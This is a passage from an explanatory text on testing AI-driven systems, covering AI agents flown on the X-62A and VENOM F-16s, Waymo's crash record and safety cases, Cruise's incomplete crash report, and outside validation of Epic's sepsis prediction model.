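The magazine Aerospace America reports that the engineers used simplified simulations and varied them at random. Suppose the real aircraft rolls 5 percent more slowly than the simulator predicts. An agent that has practised only with the simulator's roll rate may turn too late. If training varied the roll rate by 10 percent either way, the agent has already flown something like the real aircraft. Random variation makes the agent less dependent on one simulator, but only for the properties that engineers thought to vary.

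The best of dozens of agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew in about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then responded to a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the agent had escaped the missile, failed to escape it, or exceeded a safety limit.

In one test, the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A monitor could have stopped the turn if it exceeded a limit on negative g, but could not have determined whether the turn was a clever escape or a mistake. Judging that takes an experienced fighter pilot and many trials against realistic missiles.

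The project did not try to answer that question. In some scenarios escape was impossible, and the team wanted to know whether the agents would behave in flight as they had in simulation. The participants agreed that they did, and Lockheed Martin describes the transfer as robust over more than 100 test points. Neither account includes a numerical comparison between simulation and flight, or the agents' escape rate. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) quotes an executive at Lockheed Martin, which built the agent, calling one response "tactically appropriate".

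The simulated missile also made the test easier, because the agent did not have to detect it with a real sensor. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, noted that the X-62A had not yet dealt with real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Lockheed Martin later flew the X-62A with a real infrared sensor, as it announced in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The sensor tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights. The announcement does not give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate. A tracking error could lead an agent to intercept the wrong aircraft without breaking any limit on altitude or load.

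### Without the safety pilot

The Air Force is now extending these tests to ordinary F-16s. Its VENOM programme has modified six of them, adding an automatic throttle and an interface that lets software fly the aircraft. Test pilots flew the first in June 2026 to check that the modifications were safe, and an AI agent took control in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Preparation included ground tests and simulations dating back to 2024. DARPA (2026) says the pilot can switch between human and AI control with a switch, and that engineers left the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA does not say how the agent was trained or how many flights it made.

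The VENOM hardware should also keep the agent within its limits and the aircraft's safe range of flight, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). A pilot will always be on board to take over. This is sensible for a test aircraft, but DARPA hopes the work will help human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which won't have that safeguard.

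The X-62A's clean record in the dogfights is limited evidence about the safety of such aircraft. Suppose none of the 21 flights had needed a takeover. A system that needs one on 13 percent of its flights would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of achieving that result. The agents and the software also changed between flights, so the 21 flights did not test a single fixed system. No practical number of test flights could show directly that a system meets the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures.

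The safety pilot also has duties besides pressing a switch. In Have Remy, the crew took off, chose the scenario, took over after each run and landed. They could also respond to dangers that nobody had written into the monitor, such as the loss of speed in the Guardrails tests. On an uncrewed aircraft, the automatic fallback has to do all of this alone or wait for a remote operator, whose radio link an enemy may jam. The Air Force has flown a learned agent with nobody aboard, on the XQ-58A, but one three-hour flight over a test range is little evidence of how well the aircraft's fallback would handle a failure.

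VENOM could produce better evidence if its pilots sometimes let the automatic fallback complete a recovery while they were still high enough to step in. The Air Force could then count how often the fallback succeeded, how often the monitor acted unnecessarily, and how often the pilot had to intervene because the monitor had not. The last count matters most for uncrewed use, because each case is a danger that the monitor's designers missed.

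## Driverless cars: evidence from miles driven and the safety case

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. It must report its crashes to a federal regulator, which publishes the reports, so outsiders can study its record without seeing the software, the training data or the company's paperwork. How much they can learn depends mainly on how rare the failures are.

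### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each unit of use, such as a mile or a flight hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of completing n units without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If this chance is only 5 percent, a clean record is good evidence that the true failure rate is below p, because a worse system would rarely be so lucky. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives the length of the test:

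n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

A tester needs about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

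The table applies the rule to four kinds of failure. The first two rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

| Failure | Rate to beat | Failure-free use needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million miles |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| Road death, United States | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
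| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Two papers from 1993 explained what the last row means for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can measure such low failure rates by testing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take 34 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by combining several independently written programs, but calculating the combined failure rate requires assuming that the programs rarely fail together, and confirming that assumption would take just as long.

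Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, then at City University in London, asked what a clean record says about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has this chance of running for another s hours:

t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 hours without one is one half, and the chance of running another billion is about one in a million. Anyone who believes the system is much safer than that needs a reason other than the test. Both papers were about ordinary software, but the same arithmetic applies however a system was built.

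### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the data on human drivers come from police records.

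| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count, not errors in the human estimate. Chance in Waymo's count is the main source of statistical uncertainty because human drivers cover billions of miles. The count of three serious crashes could rise, since Waymo relies on police reports to classify them and some reports may not have arrived. A fourth serious crash would lower the reduction to 93 percent.

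Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so a fleet with one or two deaths might be safer than human drivers or just lucky.

The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Crash with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
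|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. In most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, therefore, another driver probably hit the Waymo. The software can still be at fault in such a crash, since a car that brakes for no good reason can cause the driver behind to hit it.

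The reduction also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in Los Angeles (0.86 per million miles) and Atlanta (0.81). But the reduction is 65 percent in Los Angeles and 87 percent in Atlanta, because the estimated human rate is much lower in Los Angeles (2.49) than in Atlanta (6.44). Waymo adjusts these estimates to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury count, because people do not report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

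The human estimate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for measuring how robotaxis affect road safety today, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive driver needs a different comparison. If impaired drivers covered a tenth of the miles and had half of the injury crashes, leaving them out would lower the human rate by 44 percent and shrink Waymo's reduction from 82 to 68 percent. Waymo says the real figure is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles impaired drivers cover. Insurers can separate drivers by the age of their car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 90 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in recent models.

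### What outsiders found

Waymo's own researchers developed its method in peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The main result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

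Teoh and colleagues independently checked Waymo's crash record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 68 percent reduction has an interval of about 60 to 76 percent, which accounts only for chance. The researchers' judgment about which crashes to count could change the result more. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 37 percent.

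The results by city were less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had 4 percent more crashes than human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, but its figure covers later years and counts only injury crashes. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's.

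IIHS is more critical of the monitoring system. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its miles, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types. This method covers every company, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

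The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and that another incident involved highway police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then left freeways in all its markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt at the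 construction site, so even a crash count that included freeways would have missed this danger.

### When the software changes

Waymo regularly replaces its software, so the 271 million miles come from many versions of the system. Suppose one release drives 10 million miles before the next replaces it. It would have about 38 injury crashes at the human rate and about 7 at Waymo's average rate, a difference that would be easy to detect. But even at the human rate, it would have only about two crashes with a serious injury or death. A release no safer than a human driver would have a 12 percent chance of having none, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the release prevents the worst crashes.

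Waymo replies that safety researchers often combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic braking. The combined data measure the effect on road safety so far. Waymo decides whether a new release is ready by testing it against set criteria. On this view, the long record is evidence about the company's process, which has produced many safe releases. The argument is reasonable if the next change resembles earlier ones, but even a small change can have effects that its developers did not look for.

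Waymo described one such change, released on 20 August 2025, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known trouble with school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it past the bus while the stop arm was still out. American law requires drivers to wait because children may be crossing.

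Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations related to the fault. Nobody had been hit, so the fault did not appear in the crash statistics. It could not have appeared in the data from the millions of earlier miles either, because the cars that drove them did not have it.

The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into its effectiveness (Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

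One of these incidents had a different cause. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up students, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

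### One branch of a safety case

A developer that cannot prove safety from miles alone has to combine them with other evidence, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a set of facts that people can trust, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

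UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, requires developers of driverless vehicles and other autonomous products to write a safety case. It gives them long lists of hazards and common mistakes to address, and calls for an independent assessment. It does not prescribe a number of miles or a pass mark. Developers must also choose measurements that would show, once the vehicles are in service, that a claim in the safety case was wrong.

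A branch about school buses might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The car is acceptably safe to carry passengers on Austin's streets without a driver |
| Claim in this branch | The car passes a school bus with its stop arm out in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Argument | The current release met 3,000 such buses without passing one. By the rule of three, this supports the claim if the encounters were independent and typical of Austin |
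| Evidence | Records of the 3,000 encounters, with the software version, place, time, and video from each |
| Measurement in service | Number of buses passed per 1,000 encounters |

The branch helps an assessor find weaknesses. The limit of 1 in 1,000 may be too generous, since a fleet that met 200 stopped buses a day could pass one every five days and still satisfy the claim. The encounters may not be independent if many involved the same bus at the same stop. If they took place before August 2025, they involved a different release.

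After an update, the developer must therefore decide which evidence still applies. It can rerun a simulation overnight, but collecting another 3,000 real encounters might take weeks. In the school-bus case, an engineer could easily have assumed that a change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour had nothing to do with stop arms, and left this branch of the safety case unchanged. The branch also needs a claim about the remote assistants, because if they can tell the car to proceed, it may pass the bus even when the software works correctly.

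Much of this difficulty has little to do with machine learning. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that any automated car, whether or not it uses machine learning, will meet situations on the open road that its developers did not foresee. A hand-written rule about blocking buses could have caused the same failure. Machine learning adds further doubts, such as whether the training images included enough buses. For both kinds of doubt, Nolte and colleagues call for monitoring cars in service and for processes that can take the whole fleet off the road if a serious assumption proves false.

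### What a non-specialist can judge

A school-bus driver could assess much of this branch of the safety case without understanding neural networks. The driver might ask about buses on the other side of the road, bus drivers who wave cars past, and routes for disabled students, where boarding may take longer. Checking the software version and the dates of the encounters takes more patience than expertise.

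Other parts of a safety case are harder to assess. If the evidence came from a simulator, someone has to judge whether simulated buses look enough like real ones to the car's sensors. Someone also has to judge whether the claims are sufficient as a whole. A full safety case has many branches, and a non-specialist who finds each one convincing may not notice that the branch on remote assistants is missing.

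Outsiders also need to see the safety case. Waymo's safety page explains the purpose of its safety case but does not set out the claims or the evidence. The public can therefore check Waymo's crash statistics more easily than the argument on which the company bases each release.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommended that engineers instead try to show how the system could cause an accident.

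In 2006, a British military surveillance aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. In an official review in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that work on the safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years.

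Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can at least challenge a written argument. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that developers record "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false. In the school-bus branch, one defeater would be "the software may move the car because it is blocking the bus". The developer must then rule it out with evidence or leave it in the document as an open doubt.

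This is a good answer if the people who write the defeaters want to find faults. A developer under pressure to launch could list twenty weak objections and refute them all. An authority could reduce this problem by having people outside the project write some of the defeaters, and the bus driver would be a good choice for this branch. Leveson's method depends on the same motivation, since a team can also search halfheartedly for possible accidents.

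### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

The reliability of a safety case or a crash record depends on the information the company supplies. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after side impacts.

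Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video more than a week after the collision. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

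The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but that a poor internet connection probably interrupted it. The employees knew about the dragging but did not describe it, relying on the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no evidence of a deliberate plan to deceive them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

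The DMV needed the whole video to recognise the danger, but it did not need experts in machine learning. Cruise's first report would have correctly added one injury crash to the statistics while hiding what the software had done wrong.

The school-bus cases came to light differently, because Austin's school district had its own evidence from bus cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The district listed 19 incidents in a letter to Waymo. Only Waymo could explain why its cars were passing the buses, so NHTSA still had to ask the company for information. In an email, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at the times when children board, as the district had requested, and whether it had developed a fix.

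Regulators can reduce this dependence by requiring companies to hand over the complete video and logs after every serious crash and penalizing omissions. They can also collect evidence from police, road crews and school districts. Neither source shows how often a car comes close to making a mistake without anyone outside noticing, so regulators will still depend partly on the company.

### Approval before sale, and the UN rules

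Countries differ on whether a regulator must approve a car before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and can order recalls. States such as California also require permits for driverless operation. Europe and Japan require an authority to approve each type of vehicle first, usually under rules agreed at the United Nations.

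The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists the main text as UN Regulation 185. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries outside the UN's approval system, including the United States. The proposal for that text would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and report on their vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

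The rules set few numerical limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a system that has to drive almost anywhere, since no list of tests could cover every road. But two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions, and each needs staff who can notice when part of the argument is missing. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning and cautioned against treating them as proof that the technology works.

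Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the 1958 agreement that governs these rules, member countries have six months to object after the UN formally notifies them, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of December 2026. The United States is not a party to that agreement. It is a party to the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, but it would have to write that regulation's requirements into its own law before they applied to Waymo.

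## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals testing a product they could not inspect

A hospital that buys prediction software already has most of the evidence needed to check it, unlike the regulators who depended on Cruise for the video of its crash. The hospital's own records show what the software predicted and what then happened to each patient. Researchers at the University of Michigan used such records to test a widely sold model that predicts sepsis and found that it missed two thirds of the cases.

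Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until afterwards, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4 percent increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed.

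Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside this software and scores each patient from 0 to 100. The model multiplies items from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total to a score. It is far simpler than the neural networks in an aircraft or a car. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) from three organisations that it did not name. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the Michigan researchers were concerned that the proprietary model was opaque, while Epic said its customers had "complete transparency". A customer who could see every weight would still not have had the patient records used to develop the model.

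### The Michigan test

The Michigan study appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored patients every 15 minutes. The team counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (about 7 percent) involved sepsis.

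The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

The team counted an alert whenever a score reached 6. For every 1,000 admissions, the results work out as follows, rounded so that the totals add up:

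| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have had to check 181 patients to find 22 with sepsis, about eight checks per case. If they had picked 181 patients at random, they would have found 12. Doctors had given antibiotics in good time to 17 of the 22, so the alert might have changed the treatment of the other five.

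The figure of eight checks per case assumes that staff respond only to a patient's first alert. If they re-examined patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. The disease had changed the mix of patients, a distribution shift, and left staff less time to answer even correct alerts.

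### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration. It said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. But Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 for its alerts, and 6 is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A higher threshold would have reduced the 159 false alarms, but it could only have increased the 44 missed cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

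Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the study, or five in every 1,000, whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Finding each of them took 38 alerts, which may be worthwhile if a check takes a minute but not if nurses learn to ignore the alerts. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Both results could be true, because the Michigan study did not measure deaths and an alert that is usually wrong may still make staff look at sick patients more often.

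Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected to how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset, but did not accuse the company of miscalculating. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss cases.

### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

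The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The model picks up the order, and its score rises at 2:15. The patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 2:55. An evaluation based on that definition would credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

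Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. Using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, they recalculated the results with fewer and fewer of the model's scores. Signs of treatment include antibiotics, intravenous fluids, and orders for blood cultures or lactate measurements, two tests that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were right |
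|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5 percent of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 4.9 percent of all patients, so an alert at that stage carried practically no information. Some of the drop might occur with any model, because a patient's record contains less data earlier in the stay.

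The Michigan researchers worked this out from the scores and the times of doctors' orders, without the model's weights. They could not establish how much of the failure came from the antibiotics input, the billing codes, or differences between Michigan's patients and those at the three unnamed organisations. Epic could have retrained the model without antibiotics and compared the two versions, but a hospital with only the finished product could not.

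Michigan's result fits a wider pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally scored lower in outside tests than in Epic's own, and that their scores varied widely. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, according to TechTarget. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. This finding helps a cancer centre decide whether to trust the model, but it doesn't explain the model's errors.

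### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction. The new model combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients.

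In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted it to their own records. For each system, the team found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

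| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters | Patients with an alert per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | about 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 64 | about 150 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 35 | about 85 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | about 55 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and Epic's own estimate of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right this time. But between 74 and 87 percent of the patients with an alert did not have sepsis. The alert thresholds also differ so much between hospitals that one could not safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

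Even 60 percent is a favorable estimate. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60 to 42 percent.

Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. A patient-level test uses the highest score of the stay before sepsis, so a single high score on the fourth day is enough to count the patient as flagged. Staff, however, have to decide how to respond to each score as it appears. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated 31,951 stays both ways and found an AUROC of 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by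 score.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new model at Mass General Brigham in Boston for about six months without showing its scores to clinicians, before deciding whether to use it. The same scores for 198,494 encounters gave AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three established definitions of sepsis. The 0.89 was for Sepsis-3, the definition used in training. Easy cases raised that figure considerably, because two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The new model seems to depend less on treatment than the old one. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture did not lower its AUROC for Sepsis-3, although excluding those recorded after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75.

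None of these tests shows whether the new model saves lives. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

### Why black-box access was enough

A hospital could test the model because it recorded patients' outcomes and sepsis is common. With 2,552 cases, the Michigan team could estimate the share that the model caught to within about 2 percentage points. A small hospital with 50 cases a year could estimate that share only to within about 13 points from a year of data.

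Hospitals also had their own patients' outcomes. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients is testing it where it will be used, whereas PilotEye's auditors have to ask whether the test images resemble the places where pilots will fly. If the hospital's test patients arrive after the developer has finished training, the hospital can be sure that none of them are in the training data without seeing Epic's records.

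The work required doctors and statisticians, but no specialists in machine learning. Their most useful knowledge was about hospitals, for example that doctors who order a blood culture are already worried about the patient.

The timing of a test matters because the alerts affect outcomes once staff act on them. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a false alarm can be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The silent test in Boston avoided this problem and spared patients the effects of a bad model. The original model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan study came out, and Wong and colleagues say health systems still commonly adopt such tools without testing them first.

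Many systems lack these conditions. Nobody keeps a list of the gliders that PilotEye and the pilot both failed to see. Mid-air collisions are recorded, but any one airline has too few to learn much from them. An army may never find out what was inside a vehicle it destroyed.

### What the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition for exclusion is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now holds that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the functions the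 FDA still treats as devices.

On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis alert from another company, Bayesian Health. Company officials call it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The company used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

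The older product was the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The FDA's published comparison (2026) shows that two products can differ considerably and still be called equivalent. The ImmunoScore makes one prediction from up to 22 measurements, after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. The new device uses 115 and monitors adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran's results for Epic's model suggest that this is a harder task, so a hospital should not take the equivalence as a sign that the two are equally accurate. The public summary also names groups for whom the company has not validated the new device, including children, maternity patients and people who have had surgery in the past 90 minutes.

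### Approving changes in advance

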